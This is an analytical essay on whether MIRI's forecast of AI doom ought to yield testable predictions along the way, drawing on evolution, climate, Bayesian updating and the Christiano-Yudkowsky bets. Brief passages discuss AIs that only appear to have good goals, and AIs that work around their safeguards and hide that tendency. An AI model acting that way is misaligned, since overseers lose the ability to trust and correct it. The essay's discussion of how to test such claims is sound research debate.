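Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth chapter describes an alien who knows how humans evolved and tries to guess which foods they will like once they have technology. The alien doesn't think of ice cream. The example is meant to show that knowing how a mind was trained doesn't let anyone predict what it will want.

The alien could still have made less detailed forecasts. If it had visited six million years ago with a perfect understanding of natural selection, it could have predicted that the apes' descendants would enjoy energy-rich food and sex and would mostly look after their children, since animals without those tastes would have left fewer descendants. It might also have noticed that the apes' genes gave them these tastes but no interest in genes. It could then have predicted that if their descendants ever gained enough control over their surroundings, they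 would find ways to satisfy their tastes without having more children. Contraception is one such way, though the alien wouldn't have needed to foresee the particular device.

It would have had more trouble predicting that these apes would dominate the planet. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that we probably wouldn't have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing any example of it.

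Whether the outcome looks like a failure by natural selection's standard depends on what the alien measures. There are more than eight billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, so human genes have spread very well. But almost nobody tries to copy their own genes as much as possible, and in most rich countries women now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration.

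The answer also depends on when the alien looks. If some people have a heritable tendency to want children for their own sake, contraception gives that tendency a new advantage, and over many generations it should spread. Low birth rates may therefore be temporary, so the alien would have to specify which century it was forecasting.

Contraception is decent evidence that the goals of a creature produced by selection can differ from what selection favoured, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI's goals would be lethal.

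### Fisher's sex ratio

Biologists can sometimes forecast the result of evolution much better than the alien could. The philosopher Elliott Sober used one such case in a 1983 paper, "Equilibrium Explanation". Most explanations of an event describe the causes that led to it. An equilibrium explanation shows that the event would have happened from any of a wide range of starting points, so it can leave out the actual history.

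Sober's example was the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation for why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, who together produce 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so a male has 6 offspring on average and a female has 3.

If the next generation has the same proportions, a mother whose three children are all sons can expect 18 grandchildren, while a mother with three daughters can expect only 9. Any heritable tendency to have sons will therefore spread, and the proportion of males will rise. If it rises until there are 200 males and 100 females, a male averages 3 offspring and a female 6, and natural selection favours daughters. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal. With 150 of each sex and 600 offspring, males and females both average 4.

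Somebody who knew that natural selection favors parents who produce more of the rarer sex could predict the final sex ratio without knowing the starting ratio or any in between. David Conover and David Van Voorhees tested this prediction in 1990 with Atlantic silversides, small fish whose sex depends partly on water temperature. They kept captive populations at constant temperatures that at first produced far too many fish of one sex. Over the following generations, the rarer sex became more common until the numbers were about even.

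The forecast depends on two conditions that don't always hold. Parents must differ genetically in the proportion of sons they have, or selection can't change the ratio. Sons and daughters must also take about the same resources to raise, because Fisher's argument strictly predicts that parents will put equal resources into each sex. If a son took twice as much food to raise as a daughter, parents would have half as many sons as daughters.

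William Hamilton showed in 1967 what happens when brothers compete with each other for mates. In some tiny wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same place, and the young mate there before the daughters fly off. In the simplest version of Hamilton's model, if n mothers share a site, natural selection favours a proportion of sons of

(n − 1) / 2n

A wasp laying eggs on her own should have just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. When two mothers lay together, 25 per cent of their offspring should be sons, rising to 45 per cent for ten mothers and nearly 50 per cent for a very large number. A forecaster who applied Fisher's 50 per cent ratio to these wasps without checking how they mate would confidently predict the wrong proportion of sons.

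The equal ratio is also not the best one for the population as a whole. If each female can have three young however few males there are, 300 animals will produce 450 young when 150 are female, but 855 when 285 are. Farmers keep only a few bulls for this reason. Someone who assumed that evolution does what is best for a species would have predicted the wrong ratio, which supports Christiano's point that we need to know exactly what is under selection.

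### Replaying the tape

The sex ratio is a single number, so we can't infer from it whether evolution's larger results were predictable. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that they weren't. He wrote about the Burgess Shale, a deposit in the Canadian Rockies containing fossils of strange sea animals roughly 500 million years old. He thought an observer at the time could not have told which of them would leave descendants. He expected that if we could rewind the tape of life and play it again, different animals would survive and almost certainly nothing like us would evolve.

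Gould's book celebrated Simon Conway Morris's research on these fossils, but Conway Morris came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of convergence, in which unrelated species evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. Bats and toothed whales both find their prey by echo. Conway Morris thinks there are so few good solutions that species keep evolving the same ones, and that something like human intelligence was very likely to appear eventually.

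The two men were partly forecasting at different levels of detail. Octopuses and vertebrates each evolved an eye with a lens, but the nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells in an octopus's eye and in front of them in ours, which gives us a blind spot that octopuses don't have. Someone who predicted an eye with a lens would have been right about both groups, but someone who predicted a blind spot would have been right only about vertebrates.

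Convergence is easy to overrate because a list of solutions that evolved repeatedly leaves out those that didn't. Powered flight evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but only one lineage has built a machine. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats for most of its history, and nothing like a deer or a kangaroo evolved there. Large flightless birds called moa did much of the grazing. The evolution of human intelligence on Earth is also weak evidence that such intelligence was likely to evolve, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did.

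### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski found a way to repeat a small part of evolution many times. In February 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and fed them all the same small amount of glucose. Each day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of every population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). The researchers also froze samples every 500 generations, so they could later revive the ancestors and let them compete with their descendants.

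The bacteria in all twelve populations evolved larger cells and became fitter, meaning that they grew faster than the ancestor when the two competed. By 50,000 generations, their average fitness was about 1.7, so they doubled about 17 times for every 10 doublings of the ancestor.

Even the rate of improvement was fairly predictable. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski took a simple curve in which fitness keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and fitted it to the first 20,000 generations. It accurately predicted fitness over the next 30,000. A curve in which fitness levels off at a maximum predicted too little improvement.

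The flasks had always contained citrate, a second possible food, but *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, some of the bacteria in one flask began to grow on citrate, and that population eventually became several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after more than 60,000 generations.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to test whether this was just very rare luck. If the ability needed only a single rare mutation, bacteria from any period should have had the same small chance of acquiring it. If it depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later samples should have had a better chance.

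The researchers found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples did evolve the ability again, but rarely. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000, this population had acquired at least one mutation that made the change easier. So history mattered and, as with Pólya's urn, someone who examined the population halfway through could in principle have made a better forecast.

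Another laboratory showed how much the result also depended on selection pressure. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions where citrate was almost the only food. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria had glucose every day, so they were under much weaker pressure to use citrate.

This closely resembles Christiano's argument about chimpanzees. One population took 31,000 generations to evolve an ability that appeared quickly and repeatedly when researchers selected for it. But Van Hofwegen's team already knew that *E. coli* could evolve the ability and which food would select for it. AI developers may not know which simple change would make their systems much more capable, so they can't be sure of finding it early.

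### Which features were predictable

Selection acted directly on the sex ratio, the bacteria's fitness and camera eyes, and populations could reach each of these outcomes in many ways. A forecaster who knew the selection pressures could have predicted all three in outline, and the first two numerically. Nobody could have predicted from the starting conditions which flask's bacteria would evolve the ability to use citrate, or when, because that depended on an unusual sequence of mutations. Ice cream and moon rockets would have been even harder to predict, because they were by-products of abilities and tastes that had evolved for other reasons.

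AI's capabilities seem to belong with the predictable features, because many companies select for them directly and can improve them in many ways.

The two sides disagree about whether an AI's goals are more like a trait breeders select for or a by-product of selection. If Christiano is right that developers can select for friendliness much as breeders do, they could forecast the result fairly well, at least until AIs far surpass them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training rewards only the appearance of good goals, an AI's real goals are a by-product, like our taste for ice cream. In that case, biology gives us little reason to think we could predict those goals in any detail, and the strong endpoint claim still depends on MIRI's argument that almost any such goals would be fatal.

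## Must a theory that forecasts the endpoint also forecast something along the way?

MIRI's communications strategy (May 2024) aimed to persuade major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It left demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to other groups. MIRI thought that nobody could yet demonstrate the abilities that worried it most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". This makes it harder to decide whether to believe MIRI, because we usually learn to trust forecasters by seeing some of their earlier forecasts come true.

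Barnett raised the problem in a comment on the strategy. He praised MIRI's candour but complained that its arguments were informal, relied heavily on analogies and were hard to pin down. He thinks the history of technology is a reason to start from a low probability of doom, and that a purely theoretical argument, especially a vague one, shouldn't move people far from it.

Barnett then argued that if MIRI's model of AI can support sweeping claims with high confidence, MIRI should almost certainly be able to use it to make novel predictions about the world before doom, which others could use to test the model. A prediction is novel if people who reject the model wouldn't have made it anyway. He knew of no major novel prediction that MIRI had got right in the previous twenty years.

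Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out that "would seem to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting and prediction, without good reason".

Forecasts are usually less accurate the further ahead they go. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a five-day weather forecast is right about 90 per cent of the time, but a forecast for ten or more days ahead is right only about half the time. A coin-tossing game shows why errors tend to grow. If a player steps left for heads and right for tails, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so it is two steps after four tosses and ten steps after 100. The end can be easier to predict than the middle only if something makes different paths lead to the same result, as when ice melts in hot water.

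A former MIRI researcher told Barnett that a model can predict doom without giving practical insight into AI progress. The researcher expected somebody to build a unified, goal-directed AI but had little idea how or when the first company would do it. That is a fair reason not to predict dates or engineering details, but Barnett hadn't asked for those in particular, and almost any novel prediction would have helped.

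### Weather and climate

The commenter quetzal_rainbow replied that Yudkowsky's position was "pretty standard". We can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100, although we can't predict the weather two months ahead.

Barnett answered that weather is a single value and climate is an average. Averages are easier to predict than single values, whatever period they cover. If a town's July temperature varies by about 2°C from year to year, the average of 30 Julys varies by about 2/√30, or 0.4°C. This holds for both the next 30 years and the last 30 years of the century. Barnett thought Yudkowsky's claim was more like saying that the climate in 2040 is harder to predict than the climate in 2100, which he considered false.

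quetzal_rainbow thought it could sometimes be true. Suppose, as one disputed projection has it, that the Gulf Stream will collapse at some point before 2095, with 2050 as the middle estimate. We could then be at least 95 per cent sure that it will have stopped by 2100, but only about 60 per cent sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. The reasoning is sound, and it is the same as for a radioactive atom that will almost certainly decay within the hour.

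Even this forecast can lose credibility early, though. Suppose we give it a 50 per cent chance of being right and spread the date of the collapse evenly over the 70 years from 2025 to 2095. The chance that the current is still flowing in 2060 is then 50 per cent if the forecast is right and 100 per cent if the current is stable. So if it is still flowing in 2060, the forecast's probability falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

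MIRI's strong claim is that superintelligence would kill us if somebody built it, so we can't test the claim in this way just by waiting. Twenty more years without superintelligence would count against people who expected it sooner, but we would know no more about whether it would kill us.

Another pseudonymous commenter, 1a3orn, argued that someone who really knows how a process ends can usually make some predictions about the middle that follow from their theory, though generally not arbitrary ones such as tomorrow's weather. People who forecast the climate in 2100 almost always forecast it for 2040 and 2070 as well, and 1a3orn would be suspicious of anyone who didn't.

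A simple calculation shows how a forecast of warming by 2100 is connected to forecasts for earlier years. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. If people emit 40 billion tonnes a year from 2025, they will emit 3,000 billion tonnes by 2100, causing about 1.35°C of further warming. The same figures give about 0.27°C by 2040 and 0.81°C by 2070. If average temperatures rose by 0.8°C between 2025 and 2040, scientists would have to revise their forecast for 2100.

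One participant doubted that anyone can predict the climate in 2100, since fusion power or deliberate cooling of the atmosphere might change it. Climate scientists deal with this by making conditional forecasts, each assuming a certain path of emissions. MIRI's forecast is conditional too, so it can't be faulted for being conditional. But climate scientists can also use the same model to say what we should see in fifteen years if the condition holds, which MIRI so far mostly hasn't done.

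Climate forecasts also show that people can reasonably trust a forecast of conditions no one has observed. RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, explains why programs that learn to forecast weather from past data can't learn to forecast climate the same way. Weather forecasters have 45 years of skilful predictions to check against, and most new weather resembles something in the record. The record of skilful climate predictions is much shorter and covers only a small range of the influences that warm or cool the Earth, so the climate of 2050 or 2100 lies completely outside that record.

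Confidence in climate forecasts for 2100 comes largely from physics that scientists have tested, including in laboratories and against the warming so far, and not from having forecast earlier centuries correctly. Yudkowsky could fairly say that he too is reasoning from causes rather than from a long record of similar cases, but he would still need to show that somebody has tested his account of the causes.

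### Asteroids, epidemics and nuclear war

1a3orn also gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer can generally say where telescopes will see it before then, even without knowing its colour. In February 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. New sightings narrowed down its orbit and within about a week had almost ruled out an impact. Another critic of MIRI has said that if somebody prophesied an asteroid strike, we would want to know where to look in the sky before we moved into underground bunkers.

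People who predicted early on that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months were also predicting how many it would infect by the second month. If ten people have a disease and the number of infections doubles every week, there will be about 10 million after 20 weeks (10 × 2²⁰) and 2,560 after eight. Health officials can check the forecast in the eighth week without knowing how hard it will be to make a vaccine. If they find only 100 infections, the forecast of 10 million is probably wrong.

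The nuclear example is about scale. People who say that a nuclear war would kill billions can explain in detail how a single bomb would kill a very large number. But it also helps MIRI's case a little. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Someone who had studied only Hiroshima and multiplied the deaths would have missed the famine. The discontinuity view implies that AI's worst effects also appear only above a certain size.

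Researchers can still test parts of the famine forecast without a war. Volcanic eruptions and large wildfires show how long particles stay in the upper air and how much they cool the ground, and farmers know how cold summers affect wheat. Similarly, some parts of MIRI's argument concern AIs much weaker than a superintelligence.

One participant agreed that knowing the end usually allows some predictions about the middle, but thought Leonardo da Vinci's argument that humans could fly because birds do was an exception. That argument also had a testable consequence, though. If heavy objects can fly, somebody should be able to build a small model that glides. The English engineer George Cayley built one in 1804, almost a century before the Wright brothers flew.

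Barnett doesn't dispute that superintelligence is possible, so the example doesn't answer him. He wanted predictions from the people who are confident of doom.

### What it costs to make no predictions

Bayes' rule tells us how much an observation should change our confidence in a theory. Suppose we give the strong endpoint claim a 30 per cent chance of being true. This is our prior probability, meaning our estimate before we see the new evidence. If the evidence had a 60 per cent chance of appearing whichever theory is true, the new probability is

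(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.30

so nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio is one, and it would still be one if both theories had given the evidence a 1 per cent chance or a 99 per cent chance. If the theory of doom gave the evidence a 20 per cent chance and its rival gave it 60 per cent, the answer is very different:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.125

The theory has fallen from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent, although the evidence was quite compatible with it.

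Some predictions about the years before superintelligence don't help us tell which theory is right. One participant who worries about catastrophe expects somebody to build a fairly safe AI that can do many office jobs before anybody builds a deadly one, but suspects that being right about this wouldn't make people take the worry more seriously. That seems right, since people who expect AI to go well also expect useful, fairly safe AIs to come first.

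The claim that nobody can predict the path implies probabilities that we can score. Suppose next year's AI progress could go in any of ten ways. Somebody who thinks the path is unpredictable should give each of them 10 per cent. A rival gives one of them 70 per cent and divides the remaining 30 per cent equally among the other nine, or about 3.3 per cent each.

If the outcome the rival thinks most likely happens, the evidence favours the rival by 70 to 10, and 30 per cent confidence that the path is unpredictable falls to about 6 per cent. If one of the other nine outcomes happens, the evidence favours unpredictability by 10 to 3.3, and the same confidence rises to 56 per cent. Someone who admits ignorance about the path therefore gains credibility against a more specific forecaster only when that forecaster is wrong.

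In this example, the specific forecaster will do better over many years than one who claims to know nothing if they are right more than about 36 per cent of the time, because each correct forecast multiplies the odds in their favour by seven and each wrong one divides them by three. A forecaster who claims 70 per cent confidence and is right only 40 per cent of the time is badly overconfident but still does better than the one who claims to know nothing.

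MIRI can escape this penalty, because its claim that superintelligence would be lethal is separate from its claim that the path is unpredictable. Someone who expects that lethal endpoint can use the best available forecasts of the next few years, including those made by gradualists. Both theories then give the same probabilities to everything before the end, so the belief in doom stays at 30 per cent however well or badly those forecasts do.

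Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, noticed that researchers at MIRI seem to have become more confident in their theory over the years. If what they observed made them more confident, they must think it was more likely under their theory than under its rivals. They could then also have observed things that should have made them less confident, but Turner found that people sympathetic to MIRI often deny this.

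His argument relies on the rule that our present belief must equal the average of our possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. Under this rule, bad behaviour by AIs can still be much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a test of a new AI has a 95 per cent chance of going well if superintelligence would be lethal and a 99 per cent chance if it would be safe. If we start out 30 per cent confident that it would be lethal, a good result lowers our confidence only to about 29 per cent. A bad result raises it to about 68 per cent, because a bad result is five times as likely if superintelligence would be lethal.

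So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat a friendly chatbot as weak evidence and an unfriendly one as strong evidence, but they can't treat the friendly ones as no evidence. Twenty independent tests that all went well would bring the 30 per cent down to about 16 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the tests aren't independent, since developers train the same habits into every model. This is partly true, and it means each extra success counts for less.

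One participant replied to Turner that much of their growing pessimism came from watching other researchers keep giving invalid reasons for hope. From this, the participant predicted that people will continue to have no clear theory of how to align AI. This is at least a prediction about what happens before the endpoint, but many gradualists would make it too. They expect developers to make AIs safe by finding and fixing faults, without a complete theory, so the continued lack of one would hardly help decide between the two views.

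### Hanson's demand for nearby tests

Past evidence might still support a theory that makes no predictions about the next few years. The economist Robin Hanson asked for such evidence in a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays.

Hanson thinks it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, meaning general concepts that leave out some details to bring out others. He argues that we should find out which are useful by testing them on things we know well, and trust only those that pass when we apply them to distant things we know little about. For example, if a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain the empty regions between galaxies, we would first ask where on Earth somebody could find or make some.

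His own test began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will keep them to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The team understood computers, one of the century's most powerful inventions, earlier than almost anyone, and used its own tools to improve them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small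 insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power through tools that rapidly improved each other. He asked why we should expect a small team of AIs to do so.

Yudkowsky thought the difference depended on how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and on how much each improvement helped with the next. In his view, this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse helped Engelbart's programmers only a little with designing the next one, and their brains stayed the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the very ability it uses to make further improvements.

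This explanation is plausible, but Yudkowsky offered it after he knew both outcomes, and an explanation that fits a few known cases is easy to find. Suppose we have three past cases, and in each one a takeover either happened or didn't. An explanation that sorts the cases at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. If somebody tries eight such explanations, the chance that at least one fits every case is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66 per cent.

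Hanson's alternative has a similar weakness. He expected the future to resemble earlier jumps in economic growth, but he counted at most three episodes in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate. Yudkowsky objected that these were too few to support a firm conclusion. He also argued that past trends may stop holding once new causes are at work, and that someone who understands those causes can then make only rough predictions, without numbers or dates. He called this approach the weak inside view.

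Yudkowsky is right that a pattern in past growth may not continue once a new kind of mind arrives. But Hanson also has a point. If Yudkowsky understands the new causes well enough to forecast the endpoint, he should be able to find a smaller case where the same causes are at work and predict what will happen there. Hanson's demand is milder than Barnett's, because that case doesn't have to be a step toward superintelligence. It could come from biology, a company's history or an experiment with a small AI.

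### Ngo, Yudkowsky and perpetual motion

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky where his confidence came from in conversations that MIRI published in November 2021. Yudkowsky thinks his claims about goals and planning follow from a deep theory that applies to any person or machine able to steer the world towards a result. He expects many proposals for safe but powerful AI to fail for the same underlying reason.

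He compared this to knowing that a perpetual motion machine won't work. An inventor can add wheels and weights until the mistake is hard to find. A physicist who understands the conservation of energy can still predict that the machine will stop, without finding the mistake or forecasting the steps in between.

Ngo accepted that some theories are deep in this way, but he wanted to see successful advance predictions before he put so much trust in one. People can easily fit a broad theory to facts they already know, or misapply it in a new area. Yudkowsky's view, broadly, is that much of the support for such a theory comes from its simplicity and how much familiar behaviour it explains.

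The history of thermodynamics supports Ngo's view. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson considered what would happen if water froze at 0°C under any pressure. Water expands as it freezes, so it can lift a weight. Somebody could freeze it under the weight, remove the weight, melt the ice and start again, getting work from nothing each time. Since that is impossible, water must freeze at a lower temperature under higher pressure.

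Thomson could also say how much lower. One gram of water expands by about 0.091 cubic centimetres when it freezes, and pushing back one atmosphere of pressure over that volume takes about 0.0092 joules. Freezing releases 334 joules, and 0°C is 273 kelvins, so for each extra atmosphere the freezing point should fall by

273 × 0.0092 / 334 ≈ 0.0075°C

Nobody had observed this effect. The next year his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, put ice and water under 8.1 atmospheres. The predicted fall in the melting point was 0.061°C, and he measured about 0.059°C.

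James Thomson derived a new, exact prediction from the principle that rules out perpetual motion. The principle has passed many tests like this one, which is partly why physicists are justified in dismissing an inventor's perpetual motion machine without examining it.

It would be unfair to expect such precise numbers from a theory of goals. Darwin's theory of natural selection had few numbers at first, and biologists accepted much of it because it explained facts they already knew. It also led to new predictions. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and he predicted that some moth there must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Zoologists described one in 1903. This is another example of 1a3orn's distinction, since Darwin could derive a prediction from his theory while knowing almost nothing about the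 future course of evolution.

MIRI's theory seems able to produce predictions like Darwin's. If planning over long periods brings a tendency to get around obstacles, then AIs trained to finish long tasks should work around their safeguards more often than equally capable AIs trained only to answer questions. MIRI would have to state this prediction, and what result would count against it, before anyone ran the comparison. MIRI also expects a sufficiently clever AI to hide such tendencies, so it would need to say at what level of ability it expects AIs to start hiding them.

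A successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. One participant in the 2024 discussion compared MIRI to the physicists who correctly expected the Higgs boson, which experimenters found in 2012. Many of them also expected to find supersymmetry, a family of further particles that would explain the boson's mass, and experimenters have found no sign of it. In the same way, MIRI could be right that AI would become extremely powerful and wrong about what powerful AIs would want.

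Martin Randall, another participant, extracted predictions from *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay that he took to be MIRI's first blog post. These included the claims that an AI can earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He thought the predictions had aged very well. But they are only about what some AI could do. If the AI company Anthropic's model Claude had turned out to have no charisma in 2025, that would not have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

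### Kokotajlo's point about rival theories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has published detailed forecasts of AI development, thinks Barnett's objection should apply to both sides. Barnett's broader claim is that MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo replies that this can only mean the theory and its rival make the same predictions.

Two theories that predict the same events until a certain date are equally untested until then. Suppose the theory that superintelligence will kill everyone and the theory that it won't both predict the same events until shortly before the end. If the lack of a test counts against the pessimists, it counts equally against the optimists. Kokotajlo thinks a person in Barnett's position should say that they find doom less likely for other reasons, and that they don't expect to change their mind, since no evidence will arrive that distinguishes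 the two theories. He added that the lack of such evidence would be unfortunate for all of us but wouldn't make the pessimistic theory any less plausible.

Equally untested theories needn't be equally probable. Barnett does have other reasons, chiefly the low prior that he draws from the history of technology. If we start with a 5 per cent probability of doom, the odds against it are 19 to 1. To reach 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour, we would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 19, or 171. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, would be enough. But if the theory and its rival predict the same observations, none can favour either, and people will still hold whatever probability they started with on the last day, whether it was 5 per cent or 90.

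Randall objected that theories can also differ in how easily they can be refuted. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he won't come again, but no single uneventful day refutes the claim that he will. Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is still a little evidence against the claim that he will, as long as that claim gave his coming some chance of happening that day. Randall thought a hypothesis deserves credit for taking a risk, and that one whose predictions include everything its rivals predict has taken less.

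Kokotajlo also distinguished between judging theories and judging people. A good forecaster looks for disagreements and offers to bet on them, whereas a fortune-teller avoids saying anything a sceptic could check. He thought MIRI's researchers were better in this respect than the average intellectual, though worse than some others who worry about AI. We can check how their bets and forecasts turned out, but a person's willingness to make them is already some evidence of how much to trust what they say.

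Kokotajlo's example weakens the case for silence about the path. Barnett said he wouldn't normally call Kokotajlo's opinions unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo considers his views on AGI similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that AI will literally kill everyone, but more than 50 per cent likely that something comparably bad will happen. So a person can hold a view of the endpoint close to MIRI's and still make detailed forecasts of the path. If Kokotajlo's forecasts succeeded, how much they supported his view of the endpoint would depend on how he made them. If he made them by extending trends in computing power, a gradualist could have made the same ones.

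People can also become more confident by reasoning, without observing anything new. One participant gave the example of a mathematician who doesn't know a theorem one day and knows it the next. Turner agreed, and said his point had been about evidence from the world. MIRI's researchers could therefore have become more confident by thinking harder. But while other mathematicians can check every line of a proof by reasoning, MIRI's argument includes premises about what training does to an AI's goals. Finding out whether those premises are true takes experiments on AIs that people can still switch off.

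## How have the two sides' forecasts turned out?

In late 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky had been saying that events keep surprising people who expect smooth progress. His examples included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano said neither had surprised him much. He argued that if Yudkowsky's view led to better predictions, Yudkowsky should be able to name one that they could check before AGI arrived.

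Christiano suggested betting on AI's scores in standard tests, on investment in AI, or on how often a steady trend would suddenly break. Yudkowsky replied that they might find little to disagree about, because both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. In his scenario, business continues as usual until the world abruptly starts to end. He asked Christiano to write down his view of the next five years and offered to point out anything he disagreed with. If there was nothing, Christiano would still earn credit for being right.

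Christiano replied that a list from him alone wouldn't help anybody decide between them, and he wanted probabilities from both men. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five independent, surprising events a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gives each 5 per cent. The probability that none happens is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, on Yudkowsky's numbers and 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, on Christiano's, so that outcome would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happens, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by about two to one.

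The two sides couldn't agree on how surprising AlphaGo had been. In a conversation from September 2021 that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best Go program was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. When he checked, he found that Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year, and that DeepMind rated its program about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra computing power and a way of measuring that made the program look stronger, he settled on about ten years.

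Even a gradualist's arithmetic shows a large jump in Go. Christiano thought that the jump was possible because few people had invested in the game, and that such jumps become rare once a technology matters economically. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a smooth measure afterwards, although Christiano's trend came from a graph drawn in 2014.

### Betting against a list

Turner later complained that Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had gone almost nowhere. Bensinger considers this unfair. He says Yudkowsky spent many hours looking for bets and repeatedly offered to bet against a whole batch of Christiano's forecasts, but Christiano never supplied much of a list.

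Suppose Christiano had listed ten forecasts and given each a 90 per cent chance, while Yudkowsky, who thinks the path is less predictable, had given each 75 per cent. If nine came true, the likelihood ratio would be (0.9/0.75)⁹ × (0.1/0.25), or about two to one in Christiano's favour. If only seven did, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by more than four to one.

Yudkowsky would still have to say how many forecasts he expects to fail, which is the kind of number Christiano had been asking him for. The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent. If all ten depended on companies spending more on AI every year, one stock market crash could make them all fail.

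Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. The world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended, somebody would spend $10 trillion training a single AI model, and good but unexceptional programmers would earn $10 million a year. Christiano said he expected only the first and was happy to bet on it. But he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case the money would be of little use to him.

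### The Olympiad bet

They found only one clear disagreement, which was about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

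Christiano at first gave AI about a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024. He raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, and in early 2022 he published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a less than 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold within its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Neither would get any credit for a silver medal, which Christiano considered much more likely than gold.

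The silver came in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that two specialised systems scored 28 points out of 42 but took longer than the contest allows. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. Only Google had officially entered and had its result certified by the IMO, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

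Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those four contests at less than 4 per cent. By his rule the hardest was usually problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which was combinatorics and therefore counted as the hardest. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. So the event Christiano thought least likely did not happen, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it.

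### How much one medal should count

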